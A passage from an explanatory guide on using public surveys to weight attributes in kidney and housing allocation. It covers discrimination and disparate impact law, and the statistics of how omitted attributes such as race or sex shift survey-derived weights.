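HHS also objected to the commissioners' adjustments for "quality of life" and "ability to function", and to their treatment of alcoholism. Liver transplants for cirrhosis were on line 366 unless alcohol had caused the disease, in which case they were on line 690, below the cut-off. HHS saw no medical reason for the difference and counted alcoholism as a disability. It said Oregon could still consider neutral factors such as cost and the prevention of death.

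In November 1992, Oregon submitted a new list that did not use the telephone survey. The commission now ranked treatments by how well they prevented death, then by their ability to make patients symptom-free, and then by cost. It put all liver transplants for cirrhosis on one line, but excluded patients who continued the habits that had damaged their liver, because those habits made a transplant less likely to work. HHS approved the plan in March 1993 with 29 conditions. One required Oregon to stop considering whether a treatment could make patients symptom-free, a criterion that arguably disadvantaged people whose disabilities made this impossible.

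A fairer survey would probably not have saved Oregon's original plan. Asking people who lived with each condition would have dealt with the bias in the ratings, but HHS also objected to any method that intentionally rationed care by linking disability with a lower quality of life. This was an agency's interpretation of the law, not a court ruling, but it has had a long influence. The National Council on Disability (NCD, 2022) cited the 1992 refusal when Oregon sought to renew its Medicaid waiver.

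Congress and HHS have since written similar limits into specific rules. The Affordable Care Act bars Medicare, which insures older people and some disabled people, from using a threshold based on quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) to decide what it will cover. A QALY counts a year in poor health as less than a year in good health. The provision also covers similar measures that discount a life because of disability (quoted in Asthma and Allergy Foundation of America [AAFA], 2023).

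*Value assessment methods* (2024), in the Code of Federal Regulations, goes further. It bars organisations that receive HHS funding from denying or limiting care with a measure that "discounts the value of life extension on the basis of disability". A negative weight for disability in a kidney model seems to fit that description, regardless of its source. Several states challenged the set of rules that includes this one. According to DREDF, a disability rights organisation, the court ended the case in 2026 by striking down only the parts about community integration, which left this ban in place.

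### A list set by parliament

US regulators objected to Oregon's list after the state had written it, whereas Germany set limits for self-driving cars in advance. The ethics commission's 2017 ban on distinguishing crash victims by personal features covers age, sex, and physical or mental constitution. A 2021 amendment to the Road Traffic Act made a similar restriction binding. An autonomous vehicle's accident-avoidance system must give human life the highest priority, and if it cannot avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

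Of the Moral Machine's six character dimensions, this rules out age, sex, fitness and social status, and it puts people before pets. It is less clear whether a car may save the larger group. The ethics commission thought that programming cars to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable, but it also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) describes German regulation of these dilemmas as still ambiguous.

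Paulo and colleagues also point out that legislatures can change the law in response to public preferences, as long as they respect constitutional rights. The Moral Machine's finding on age could therefore support a proposal to amend the German statute, if the constitution allows such an amendment. A manufacturer cannot act on the finding unless the statute changes.

### When a stand-in counts as the attribute itself

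After a designer removes the protected attributes, others that correlate with them will remain. The law usually assesses these under separate rules, by whether they produce unequal results. But courts sometimes treat a stand-in as if it were the protected attribute.

*Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993) is the leading US case on the other side of this line. The company fired Walter Biggins at 62, a few weeks before he would have completed the ten years' service needed for a pension. He argued that this was age discrimination, since employees with long service tend to be older. The Supreme Court held that firing someone to avoid paying a pension is not, by itself, age discrimination. Age and years of service are different things: a 35-year-old may have worked somewhere for ten years, and a 62-year-old may have just arrived. (Firing Biggins for that reason was still unlawful under a separate pensions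 statute.)

In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a British case, a council swimming pool gave free entry to people who had reached the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr and Mrs James were both 61, so she swam for free and he had to pay. The council wanted to help pensioners, not disadvantage men, but the House of Lords found direct sex discrimination because between 60 and 65, pension status depended only on sex. In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the US Supreme Court similarly treated a voting rule based on descent from Hawaii's early inhabitants as a rule based on race.

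Pregnancy is harder to classify, because only women become pregnant but most women are not pregnant at any given time. In 1976, the US Supreme Court decided that an employer's disability plan could exclude pregnancy without discriminating by sex, since the people still covered included both women and men. Two years later, Congress passed a law that treats pregnancy discrimination in employment as sex discrimination. A designer therefore cannot use a correlation to determine whether an attribute stands in for a forbidden one, and may need to check whether a statute has already classified it.

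Using a weaker proxy can also count as discrimination if someone chooses it for that purpose. The Court in *Hazen Paper* left open the possibility that an employer who targets people with a certain pension status because they are probably old is discriminating by age. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the deliberate use of proxies "masking". An employer that wants to reject applicants of one ethnicity could use their postcode, or search for a less obvious combination, such as a car model, a postcode and a range of birth years. In their invented example, 90% of the people who fit the combination have dark skin.

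The same would apply to a designer who added district to a kidney model because a lawyer had removed race. The law is less clear if only the respondents had race in mind when they marked down a district. *Palmore* suggests that a public hospital that knew this should not use the resulting weight, since the Court ruled out giving effect to private bias even indirectly.

### Checking a six-item kidney list

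Which attributes the law forbids depends on the country and the kind of decision. EU directives prohibit race discrimination in both health care and employment, but those on age and disability mainly cover work. National laws often go further. In the United States, the main federal law on age discrimination in employment protects only people aged 40 and over, while section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act has no minimum age. The check below is for a US hospital that receives federal money, and a lawyer would still need to confirm it.

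| Proposed attribute | Connection with a protected attribute | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | Protected | Strike out |
| Age | Protected, with exceptions | Strike out unless an exception applies |
| Drinking before diagnosis | Alcohol dependence can be a disability | Replace with a medical assessment of current risk |
| Quality of life after the transplant | May mark patients down for a disability | Strike out |
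| Years on dialysis | May correlate with race, but is distinct from it | Keep, and check for unequal results |
| Young children | Correlates with age, but is distinct from it | Passes this check, but may fail under organ law |

Sex must be excluded even if most respondents favour women. Age is more complicated, because US law allows some age distinctions that a programme needs for its normal operation or to achieve a statutory objective. The national kidney system has used age to estimate how long patients will survive after a transplant. An age weight of −2.42 taken from a public survey has no such medical basis. A hospital that defended it by citing public support would be making much the same argument as Pan Am, which cited passengers' preferences to defend hiring only women as flight attendants.

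Roggin explains that the Americans with Disabilities Act covers people whose alcohol dependence substantially limits a major life activity, but not casual drinkers. Some patients who fit the kidney survey's description of a heavy drinker would probably be covered, including some who stopped years ago. A safer version, suggested by Oregon's revised list, would let the hospital consider whether a patient's current drinking is likely to damage the new kidney.

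Quality of life has the problem that got Oregon's first list rejected. If respondents give a lower score to a patient who will still use a wheelchair after the transplant, the model gives less weight to the same extra years of life because of a disability. The hospital can instead use a medical estimate of whether the transplant will work. Years on dialysis can stay, because patients of any race can have waited a long time and there is a good medical reason to count them.

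Having young children resembles the pension status in *Hazen Paper*. Few 70-year-olds have young children, but many 30-year-olds don't either, so using this attribute isn't the same as using age, unless the designer chose it to disadvantage older patients. Discrimination law would therefore probably let Ruth's two children count in her favour, but organ law may not. The US statute that set up the national transplant system requires it to match organs with patients by "established medical criteria", and Germany's Transplant Act requires doctors to go by urgency and the chance of success. Neither standard obviously includes whether a patient has children.

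## Working out how a missing attribute shifts the other weights

Removing sex from the list of attributes for kidney allocation leaves the model with no weight for sex, but respondents may still have a preference about it. If they picture heavy drinkers as men, the weight on drinking will partly reflect their feelings about men.

Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. When a model leaves out something that influenced people's choices, the attributes correlated with it absorb part of its effect. In a survey, this can happen when respondents who cannot see a patient's sex impute it, or guess it from what they can see. In records of past decisions, the people who decided knew the missing fact, and only the analyst leaves it out. The selectors at St George's presumably knew which applicants were women. If the programmer had kept sex out of the program, its weights on other facts about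 the applicants would have absorbed some of the selectors' preference for men.

### The formula and an example

Suppose people score each patient by

$$\text{score} = b\,x + c\,a$$

Here $x$ is an attribute on the list and $a$ is one that is missing. Each is either 0 or 1, and $b$ and $c$ are their true weights. The model can only compare patients who have $x$ with patients who don't. Those who have it score $b$ more because of $x$ itself. They may also be more likely to have $a$, which is worth $c$. The model adds the two together:

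$$\text{measured weight on } x = b + c\,d$$

The last term, $d$, is the share of patients with $x$ who have $a$, minus the share of patients without $x$ who have $a$. In records, $d$ depends on the actual patients, while in a survey it depends on what respondents believe about them.

Suppose two social groups are the same size, and 70% of people in group 1 have a professional job, compared with 30% in group 0. Having a professional job ($x$) has a true weight of 1.0, and belonging to group 1 ($a$) has a true weight of 0.8. Because the groups are the same size, 70% of professionals belong to group 1 and 30% of other people do, so $d$ is 0.4. The measured weight on a professional job is 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 1.32. About 24% of this measured weight (0.32/1.32) comes from the preference for group 1.

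Now suppose respondents hold an exaggerated stereotype and think 85% of professionals belong to group 1, compared with 15% of other people. Then $d$ is 0.7 and the weight rises to 1.56, although nobody's preferences have changed.

| What respondents believe | $d$ | Measured weight on job | Part due to group | Predicted share choosing the professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A job reveals nothing about group | 0 | 1.00 | 0% | 73% |
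| The true figures (70% and 30%) | 0.4 | 1.32 | 24% | 79% |
| An exaggerated stereotype (85% and 15%) | 0.7 | 1.56 | 36% | 83% |

The stereotype would not have this effect on records, because someone who can see a patient's group doesn't need to guess it. A survey that hides the group can therefore add more group preference to the weight on jobs than a record of openly biased decisions would.

The measured weight also depends on group size. If group 1 made up only 10% of the population and the job figures stayed the same, about 21% of professionals would belong to it, compared with 5% of other people. The measured weight would be about 1.13.

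The formula is exact when respondents add their best estimate of $a$ to the score. It is approximate for a Bradley-Terry model fitted to records, because that model averages over choices people made knowing the group, and a probability that is already high cannot rise much. In the example, fitting to records would give a weight of about 1.25.

An analyst who has only the figure of 1.32 cannot recover the true weights from it. A job weight of 1.32 and a group weight of 0 would produce it, but so would a job weight of 0 and a group weight of 3.3. A missing attribute can also lower the measured weight. If respondents favoured group 0 by 0.8, the measured weight on a professional job would be 0.68, and the list would seem to rely on status less than it does.

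### What the shift does to patients

If job were the only attribute on the list, a weight of 1.32 would rank patients in the same order as a weight of 1.0. The difference matters when job is weighed against another attribute. Suppose a long wait has a weight of 1.2 and is unrelated to group. With a job weight of 1.0, a patient who has waited a long time ranks above a professional who has not. With a job weight of 1.32, the professional ranks higher because of a preference for group 1 that the model does not include as an attribute.

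This harms people in both groups. The model raises the score of every professional, including those in group 0, and leaves out the extra 0.8 that respondents would have given a group 1 patient without a professional job. But group 0 loses more overall, since 70% of its members have no professional job.

Leaving the group off the list still keeps most of the preference for group 1 out of the scores. If the model used only the true job weight, the average score in group 1 would be 0.40 higher than in group 0. With the measured weight of 1.32, the gap is 0.53. If the list included group, the gap would be 1.20. So about 16% of the direct preference for group 1 (0.13 out of 0.80) still affects the scores, or 28% with the exaggerated stereotype. These shares are for one proxy, and a list with job, district and schooling would let respondents guess the group more accurately. If the attributes together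 identified everyone's group, the whole preference would affect the scores.

### What survey respondents fill in

*Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments* (Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey, 2018) examines how people fill in missing details. Two versions of a survey question are information equivalent if changing the attribute of interest does not change respondents' beliefs about the background. A kidney survey would meet this condition if learning that a patient was a professional did not change respondents' beliefs about the patient's race, sex or family.

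The researchers expected most surveys to fail. They proposed that people roughly know which things go together in the world and update their beliefs to match. To test this, they told 3,080 Americans in 2015 about an unnamed country that was developing nuclear weapons. Half read that it was a democracy and half that it was not. Respondents then answered questions about ten other features of the country, including its region, wealth, religion and racial make-up. These questions were about the country as it had been ten years earlier, so that people would not treat the features as results of the present government.

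In the simplest version of the survey, the two halves gave different answers about all ten features. Reading the word "democracy" made people more likely to picture a rich, white, Christian country allied with the United States, even though the text didn't mention race.

Dafoe and colleagues tried three remedies. Telling respondents that the situation was general, not about a particular country, made no noticeable difference. Stating the country's alliances and trade reduced the guessing about those two features and some closely related ones, but not about religion or race. The most effective remedy was a story that made the type of government a matter of luck. In the story, an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy. If the president survived, democracy continued, and if the president died, the army took over. Because the outcome of the shooting had little to do with features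 such as the country's religion, respondents had less reason to infer them from its type of government.

A kidney survey could use this idea for some proxies, but not for race, because no such story can assign a patient's race by chance. For example, the survey could explain that a computer fault had deleted two years of waiting time from the records of randomly chosen patients, which would weaken any link between waiting time and race. But respondents might then think those patients deserved compensation, in which case their answers would no longer show how much ordinary waiting time should count.

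In a smaller experiment by the same team, which comes closer to value elicitation, respondents judged welfare applicants with names such as Emily or Latoya. The names changed what respondents believed about the applicants' backgrounds. When the description also rated the applicant as a poor or excellent worker, the names had less influence on guesses about her work experience and criminal convictions, but they still affected guesses about whether she had grown up poor and whether she would soon have another child. Race was visible in this experiment and class was hidden, but the formula also applies when class is visible and race is hidden.

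Adding more attributes therefore only partly solves the problem, and it can make it worse. Dafoe and colleagues point out that saying the country is in the Middle East would strengthen the inference from its government to its religion, because the two are more closely linked there than in the world as a whole. Naming the patient's city in a kidney survey might have the same effect if jobs and race are more closely linked in that city than elsewhere.

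### Comparing surveys that hide and show an attribute

These experiments show that people guess, but a designer also needs to know how much the guesses change the weights. The designer can estimate this by hiding an attribute from some respondents, showing it to others and comparing the resulting weights.

Political scientists used this method to study support for nominees to the US Supreme Court. Of 1,650 respondents, 764 saw invented nominees described by race, sex, age, religion and career, and 886 saw the same attributes plus the nominee's party. Among the 583 Democrats, those who did not see the party favoured black nominees over white ones, and this preference was weaker among those who did. Part of the apparent preference about race in the shorter survey seems to have depended on beliefs about the nominee's party.

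Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, added a direct measure of the guesses. They recruited about 4,500 Americans in late 2025 to consider invented candidates for mayor, and randomly divided them into three groups. One group chose between candidates without seeing their parties, and another chose with the parties shown. The third group did not see the parties either, and guessed each candidate's party instead of choosing between candidates.

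The guessers thought that 70% of Black candidates and 30% of white candidates were Democrats, so $d$ is 0.4, the same as in the example above. They thought that 57% of women and 45% of men were Democrats, which gives a $d$ of 0.12. They also thought that 75% of candidates who worked in education were Democrats.

Aklin and colleagues combined the guesses with the choices to estimate how much of each attribute's effect came from beliefs about party. Most of the effect of race came from these beliefs. Democratic respondents favoured Black candidates largely because they assumed the candidates were Democrats, and Republican respondents disfavoured them for the same reason. The effects of race apart from party were much smaller, though some were still statistically significant.

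This result also shows why an average over all respondents can be misleading. Suppose half of respondents favour group 1 by 0.8 and the other half favour group 0 by 0.8. The shifts in the weight on a professional job would cancel out in the average, even though every respondent was using the job to guess the group. A designer should therefore also compare the weights within subgroups of respondents.

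### Why the gap can mislead

The gap between the two surveys can overstate how much of the weight comes from guessing. Aklin and colleagues tested this with political experience. An earlier study had found gaps for experience, so they predicted before collecting their data that it would help candidates partly by changing beliefs about their party. They found a gap again, mainly among Democratic respondents, but guesses about party explained very little of it, and people valued experience almost entirely for other reasons.

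A gap can arise even when respondents don't use one attribute to guess another, if the value of one depends on the other. Suppose respondents assume that every patient belongs to group 1 unless told otherwise, so a job tells them nothing about group and $d$ is 0. They give a professional job a weight of 1.2 for patients in group 1 but only 0.8 for patients in group 0. When the survey hides the group, the weight on a job is 1.2. When the survey shows both groups equally often, the average weight is 1.0. The gap of 0.2 still shows that group affects people's judgement.

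This kind of dependence can also cancel out the effect of guessing and leave no gap. The political scientists who studied court nominees repeated the experiment on democracies and nuclear weapons with 1,247 people, and found that hiding a detail can even make an effect look smaller. Respondents were less willing to attack a democracy, and this reluctance more than doubled when they were told that the country wanted the weapons for a regional conflict, perhaps because respondents who weren't told this had imagined a more threatening country.

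Separating guesses from this kind of dependence requires two assumptions that random assignment does not guarantee. The first is that guessing an attribute has the same effect as being told it, so a respondent who infers that a candidate is a Democrat reacts just as if the survey had said so. The second is that people who make different guesses do not differ in how they would judge a fully described candidate, after adjusting for characteristics such as their own age and party. The second assumption would fail if, for instance, people who link race with party in the usual way were also unusually keen on Black Democrats.

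Aklin and colleagues partly checked both assumptions. They used people's guesses about party, and the choices made when parties were shown, to predict what people would choose when parties were hidden. They then compared these predictions with the remaining group's actual choices. Many of the predictions matched, but the method overestimated the effect of race among Democratic respondents and underestimated the effect of experience. After the researchers corrected for these errors, the part of the race effect that came from guesses about party became smaller but generally remained significant. The evidence that people inferred party from race is therefore strong, but the exact share of the race effect that came from those inferences is less certain.

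### A test for an attribute list

A designer can adapt this experiment to find out whether a proxy is absorbing a preference about a protected attribute. The test assigns respondents at random to one of three versions of the survey. If the groups and jobs in the earlier example were real, and respondents knew the true figures, the results would look like this:

| Version | What respondents see | What they answer | Expected result |
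|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden | Job and the other listed attributes | Who should get the kidney? | Weight on job: 1.32 |
| Shown | The same, plus the patient's group | Who should get the kidney? | Weight on job: 1.00; on group: 0.80 |
| Guess | The same as in the hidden version | Which group does this patient probably belong to? | Group 1 for 70% of professionals and 30% of others |

In the shown version, the survey should assign group and job independently, so that half the professionals belong to each group. Otherwise the two weights would be harder to separate.

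The main result is the 0.32 difference between the job weights. As a check, the group weight multiplied by the difference in guesses (0.80 × 0.40) is also 0.32, so guessing would account for the whole gap. A small mismatch is no cause for concern. For example, the hidden version will give a weight closer to 1.25 if each respondent settles on one guess instead of weighing up the chances. A large mismatch suggests that one of the assumptions has failed, or that the value of a job depends on the patient's group.

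The test needs a fairly large sample. In a question about two patients who differ only in their jobs, about 79% of respondents would choose the professional in the hidden version and 73% in the shown version. A designer would need about 840 independent answers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. If respondents held the exaggerated stereotype, about 290 would be enough. Each person can answer several questions, but one person's answers tend to resemble each other, so ten answers from one person give less information than one answer from each of ten people.

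A designer who does not know how strong the stereotype is can let the sample grow until the result is clear, but checking ordinary significance tests repeatedly would produce too many false positives. Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, provide tests that remain valid however often a researcher checks the data. In the settings they examined, these tests often reduced the sample by more than 25% on average. One of their rules stops the survey once the estimate is precise enough, whether or not it differs from zero. That rule suits this test because the designer may want to show that the gap is small, and failing to find a significant gap in a small survey does not show that. The designer should decide beforehand how large a gap would be acceptable.

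The test is simpler with records that still include the omitted attribute. An analyst can fit the model with and without that attribute and see how far the other weights move. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) does this with car insurance prices. A survey has no column for what respondents guess about the omitted attribute, so it needs an experiment.

### What can distort the test

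The most serious problem is that people may answer less honestly when they can see the protected attribute. A respondent who would favour a white patient in private may avoid doing so when the survey states both patients' races. Respondents in the study by Hannan and colleagues largely ignored race when the profiles mentioned it, perhaps because they were indifferent to it or because they knew how a preference would look.

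Dishonesty can make the gap too small or too large. Some respondents might choose the patient from their preferred group and use the job as an excuse. This would raise the weight on jobs in the shown version, perhaps to 1.2, and shrink the gap from 0.32 to 0.12. Others might become wary of all status differences once they notice that the survey concerns race, which would lower the weight on jobs and widen the gap.

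The guess version offers some protection against respondents hiding their preference. Suppose they hide most of it, so the measured group weight is only 0.2, while the job weights still differ by 0.32. Guessing should then explain a gap of only 0.08. The remaining 0.24 would suggest that people behave differently when they can see the group, although it could also mean that the value of a job depends on group. If respondents also use the job as an excuse, the figures may agree and the test may miss the problem. Listing race among several other attributes might make it less conspicuous, but a designer cannot assume that this solves the problem.

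The shown version also contains one more attribute than the hidden version, which can change the weights by itself. Fu and Li (2025), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, argue that people spread their limited attention over whatever a survey shows them. Using existing studies and new experiments, they found that an attribute's effect tends to shrink, and sometimes reverses, as the number of attributes grows. The weight on jobs might therefore fall in the shown version even if nobody cared about group. The designer can make both versions equally long by adding a filler attribute to the hidden one, such as the weekday of the patient's next appointment. The filler must not reveal anything about the protected attribute, and it may attract less attention than race would.

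Even a well-run test covers only the attribute it shows. Respondents who know a patient's race may still use the job to guess the patient's religion, health or number of children. A hospital may want to consider some of these things. If people favour professionals because they expect them to take their medicine reliably, the job's weight of 1.0 in the shown version partly reflects that expectation, and a medical assessment would be a better entry on the list than the job. The results also depend on local stereotypes and on the other attributes in the survey, so a designer should repeat the test after changing the list or moving to another country.

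Neither the Moral Machine nor the kidney surveys described earlier included this test. Freedman and colleagues showed all respondents the same three attributes, and everyone in the coin-toss survey saw the same kinds of facts about patients. Another project may have tried it, but designers cannot cite these well-known elicitations as evidence that their own weights are free of imputed race or sex.

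Such a test might find, for example, that guesses about patients' sex explain part of the weight on drinking. Freedman and colleagues identified patients only by initials, such as W.A., and did not state their sex. Suppose respondents thought that heavy drinkers were 30 percentage points more likely than light drinkers to be men, and preferred women as strongly as Bigman and Gray's forced choices implied, a weight of 1.96. Guesses about sex would then account for −0.59 of the −2.03 that the survey found for heavy drinking, or 29%. The 30 points are invented, and a preference from questions about car crashes may be much weaker when people allocate kidneys. Still, the survey's results do not rule out such an effect, because the researchers neither asked respondents whom they were picturing nor told any of them the patients' sex.

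## Judging unequal results under disparate impact law

Suppose respondents' guesses about sex add to the weight on drinking. A patient who misses out on a kidney as a result could hardly prove it, because nobody recorded the guesses, but disparate impact law doesn't require some claimants to prove it. In US law, a neutral rule has a disparate impact if it burdens one protected group more than another without adequate justification. A court can find disparate impact without finding that anyone meant to discriminate. Federal agencies spent much of 2025 and 2026 abandoning the doctrine, so a designer needs to know how it works and who can still enforce it.

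### Four cases and a three-step test

The doctrine began with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, had kept its black employees in the lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act took effect in 1965, the company added written tests for new employees who wanted better jobs, on top of the high school diploma it already required. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of black men. Employees without diplomas were already doing the better jobs well.

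The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. But the Supreme Court called such requirements "built-in headwinds" and ruled unanimously for the black employees, because neither requirement was significantly related to how well people did the work.

*Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988) extended the doctrine to subjective judgements. The bank let supervisors choose whom to promote without precise criteria. They passed over Clara Watson, a black employee, four times in favour of white candidates. The Court reasoned that if the doctrine covered only written requirements, an employer could escape *Griggs* by adding an interview to its test. Weights fitted to survey respondents' opinions should be open to challenge for the same reason.

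An employer cannot defend an unfair step in its selection process by showing that the overall result was fair. In the Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), a state agency required candidates for permanent supervisor jobs to pass a written exam before it considered anything else. About 54% of the black candidates passed, compared with 80% of the white candidates. The state then promoted 23% of all the black candidates and 14% of the white ones, and argued that this result answered any complaint about the exam. The Court disagreed by five votes to four, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other black candidates did not help those who had failed the exam.

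In *Texas v. Inclusive Communities* (2015), a housing charity argued that the way Texas awarded tax credits for low-cost housing kept black families out of white suburbs. Texas had approved credits for 49.7% of the proposed homes in areas where fewer than 10% of residents were white, and for 37.4% in areas where at least 90% were. The Supreme Court held that claimants can use disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, but only if they identify a policy that causes the gap, because it did not want to hold organisations responsible for "racial disparities they did not create". The charity then lost in the trial court because it had not identified a specific policy.

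Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department office that advises the executive branch, sets out the three steps in the statute. Housing cases follow a similar order. Adapted to an attribute list, the steps look like this:

| Step | Who has to prove it | Question about the list |
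|---|---|---|
| Disparity | The claimant | Does a particular attribute or weight cost one group places? |
| Justification | The organisation | Does that attribute serve a legitimate need? |
| Less discriminatory alternative | The claimant | Would another list serve the need with a smaller gap? |

### Measuring the disparity

The usual first check compares each group's selection rate with the highest group rate. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other agencies adopted in 1978. A ratio below four fifths (0.80) is a warning sign. If an organisation selects 35% of one group and 50% of another, the ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which fails the check. With the second group's rate at 50%, the organisation would have to select at least 40% of the first group to pass.

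This rule of thumb can flag differences that arose by chance and miss differences that matter. If each group had only 20 people, the organisation would have selected 7 from one and 10 from the other, a difference that could easily be chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the same difference in rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance. Courts therefore also look at statistical significance. The ratio also depends on which outcome the analyst counts. If 90% of one group and 98% of another succeed, the ratio of success rates is 0.92, which easily passes, but people in the first group are five times as likely to fail.

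The earlier district example shows how much a ranking can worsen the ratio. Respondents favoured the patient from the disadvantaged group 40% of the time and the other patient 60% of the time, a ratio of 0.67. The system that followed the ranking favoured them 20% and 80% of the time, a ratio of 0.25. A team should calculate the ratio from the decisions the system will make, because checking only the survey data would miss most of the gap.

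### A housing list put through the steps

No reported court decision seems to concern weights that an organisation learned by asking the public to compare people, so the analysis here is by analogy. US kidney allocation is an awkward example. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act covers race discrimination by bodies that receive federal money, including most hospitals, but since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) private claimants cannot use it to challenge disparate impact. Lower courts have disagreed about whether they can do so under section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act. Housing is a clearer example because *Inclusive Communities* held that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims.

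A hypothetical city has 850 subsidised flats and 2,000 applicants, half from each of two racial groups. It surveys residents about who should come first, using three attributes: overcrowding, dependants and ten years' residence in the city. The model fitted to their answers allocates flats to 500 people from group A (50% of its applicants) and 350 from group B (35%).

To satisfy *Inclusive Communities*, a claimant would have to trace the gap to something the city did. This is easier with a fitted model than with a panel of officials, because an analyst can remove one attribute at a time and rerun the ranking. Suppose 440 people from group A and 410 from group B get flats when the residence attribute is removed. The ratio rises from 0.70 to 0.93, which is strong evidence that residence causes most of the gap. If two correlated attributes shared the effect, removing either one might change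 little, and the claimant would have to test them together. In employment cases, Title VII lets claimants treat a whole process as one practice if they can show that its elements cannot be separated.

Under *Teal*, if the city refused to consider anyone with a criminal record and then gave extra places to group B to even out the total, the people excluded by that rule could still complain. It is less certain how *Teal* applies to a weighted sum. The exam in *Teal* was a barrier that no other strength could overcome, whereas an applicant with few years of residence can make up for it with points for overcrowding.

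### Whether "the public weighed it this way" is a justification

The city now has to explain why residence counts. Its first answer might be that residents were asked and gave it a large weight.

This answer has some merit. A public body has a legitimate interest in running a service its residents consider fair, and under *Inclusive Communities*, housing officials may consider subjective factors, such as preserving historic architecture, alongside cost and traffic. Weighing a long local connection against overcrowding is a similar judgement. No technical expert can settle it, and asking the public seems better than letting one official guess.

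But the survey only measures preferences. In an employment case, an employer can defend a test by showing that people with higher scores do better work. A moral weight can't be checked against later performance. If the model correctly predicts 85% of new respondents' choices, it accurately describes what people want, but the city still hasn't said what need the residence rule serves. Public support can't substitute for that need, because *Griggs* would mean little if Duke Power could have defended its diploma rule by surveying its customers.

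Respondents may also have taken long residence as a sign of race, in which case part of the weight they gave it is a preference about race. The city could detect this by comparing surveys that show race with surveys that hide it. It would have no good defence if the claimant challenged that part of the weight. Even the Office of Legal Counsel, which wants to narrow disparate impact doctrine drastically, regards acting on customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination.

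The most defensible position is probably that the public can help decide how much weight a legitimate reason gets, but cannot make a reason legitimate by voting for it. The city might argue that long-standing residents often care for relatives nearby, who would lose that help if the residents were moved away. The city can document that need, and the survey then supports the size of the weight given to long-term residence. A court could still ask whether ten years' residence is a sensible way to measure caring responsibilities.

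### Whether a shorter list is an available alternative

The claimant can still win by showing that another list would serve the city's need with less disparity. The obvious alternative is to drop residence, which has no downside and almost closes the gap.

Whether a shorter list of attributes counts as an alternative depends on how the city describes its need. If the aim is to match residents' choices as closely as possible, a shorter list will nearly always do worse. Suppose the full list predicts 81% of choices and the shorter one 79%. The city can say that the shorter list is less effective, and it could use the same argument to keep any attribute that respondents use, however badly that attribute affects group B. Searching for alternatives is therefore almost pointless if matching residents' choices is accepted as the aim.

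If the aim is to keep carers near the people they look after, alternatives can be tested against that aim. The city could ask applicants directly whether they care for someone nearby. That might serve the aim better than length of residence, because it would include a carer who arrived three years ago and exclude a thirty-year resident with no relatives in the city. But it would cost more to verify, and the Supreme Court held in *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989) that an alternative must be equally effective, taking cost and other burdens into account.

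How strictly to apply that requirement is disputed. Congress overrode parts of *Wards Cove* in 1991 and tied the meaning of "alternative employment practice" to the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision. The Office of Legal Counsel nevertheless relies on *Wards Cove* and would accept the employer's assessment whenever the cost or effectiveness of an alternative is reasonably debatable. Under that reading, a two-point loss in accuracy might defeat the claim.

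A designer can prepare for this argument by writing down the purpose of each attribute before collecting answers, then comparing several lists against those purposes. If the city states its aim only after someone sues, a court has reason to suspect that the city chose the aim to fit the list.

### Changing the list without discriminating

If the city saw the 0.70 ratio and immediately dropped residence, 60 fewer people from group A would get flats, and some of those who missed out might sue for disparate treatment.

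New Haven, Connecticut, held exams to decide which firefighters it could promote. On the captains' exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of black candidates passed, a ratio of 0.59. The city feared a disparate impact claim and threw out the results, and candidates who had done well sued. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for them five to four. It held that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment unless the city had a "strong basis in evidence" that using the results would make it liable for disparate impact. A ratio well below four fifths was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were not job-related or it had refused an equally valid alternative.

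Timing matters under *Ricci*. The Court also said that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it to offer a fair opportunity to everyone regardless of race. A city that tests draft lists on simulated applicants is in a much stronger position than one that publishes a ranking and then withdraws it, because at the draft stage nobody has yet earned a place that a change to the list would take away.

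In *SFFA v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The ruling makes it especially risky for the city to add points for belonging to group B until the ratio passes 0.80, because that would treat individuals differently by race. The Court still allowed universities to consider what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, if it bears on something like courage or determination. It did not rule on disparate impact, but it quoted an old principle that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly".

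It is unsettled how far that principle reaches. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. It cites Justice Samuel Alito's dissent from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case, and *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting rights decision. If the Office is right, dropping residence to help group B would be unlawful, but dropping it because it measures caring badly would be lawful, even though the resulting list would be the same. A designer should therefore judge each attribute by whether it serves its stated purpose, and record that judgement honestly. If the team's emails showed a different reason from the recorded one, an invented reason would be worse than none.

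### What changed in the United States in 2025 and 2026

President Donald Trump's executive order of 23 April 2025 made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". It directed agencies to give enforcement of such liability low priority, and many have since stopped enforcing it. The Justice Department removed disparate impact liability from its Title VI regulations in December 2025. The Transportation Department did the same to its civil rights rules in June 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds ‘Disparate Impact’ Civil Rights Regulation* (2026).

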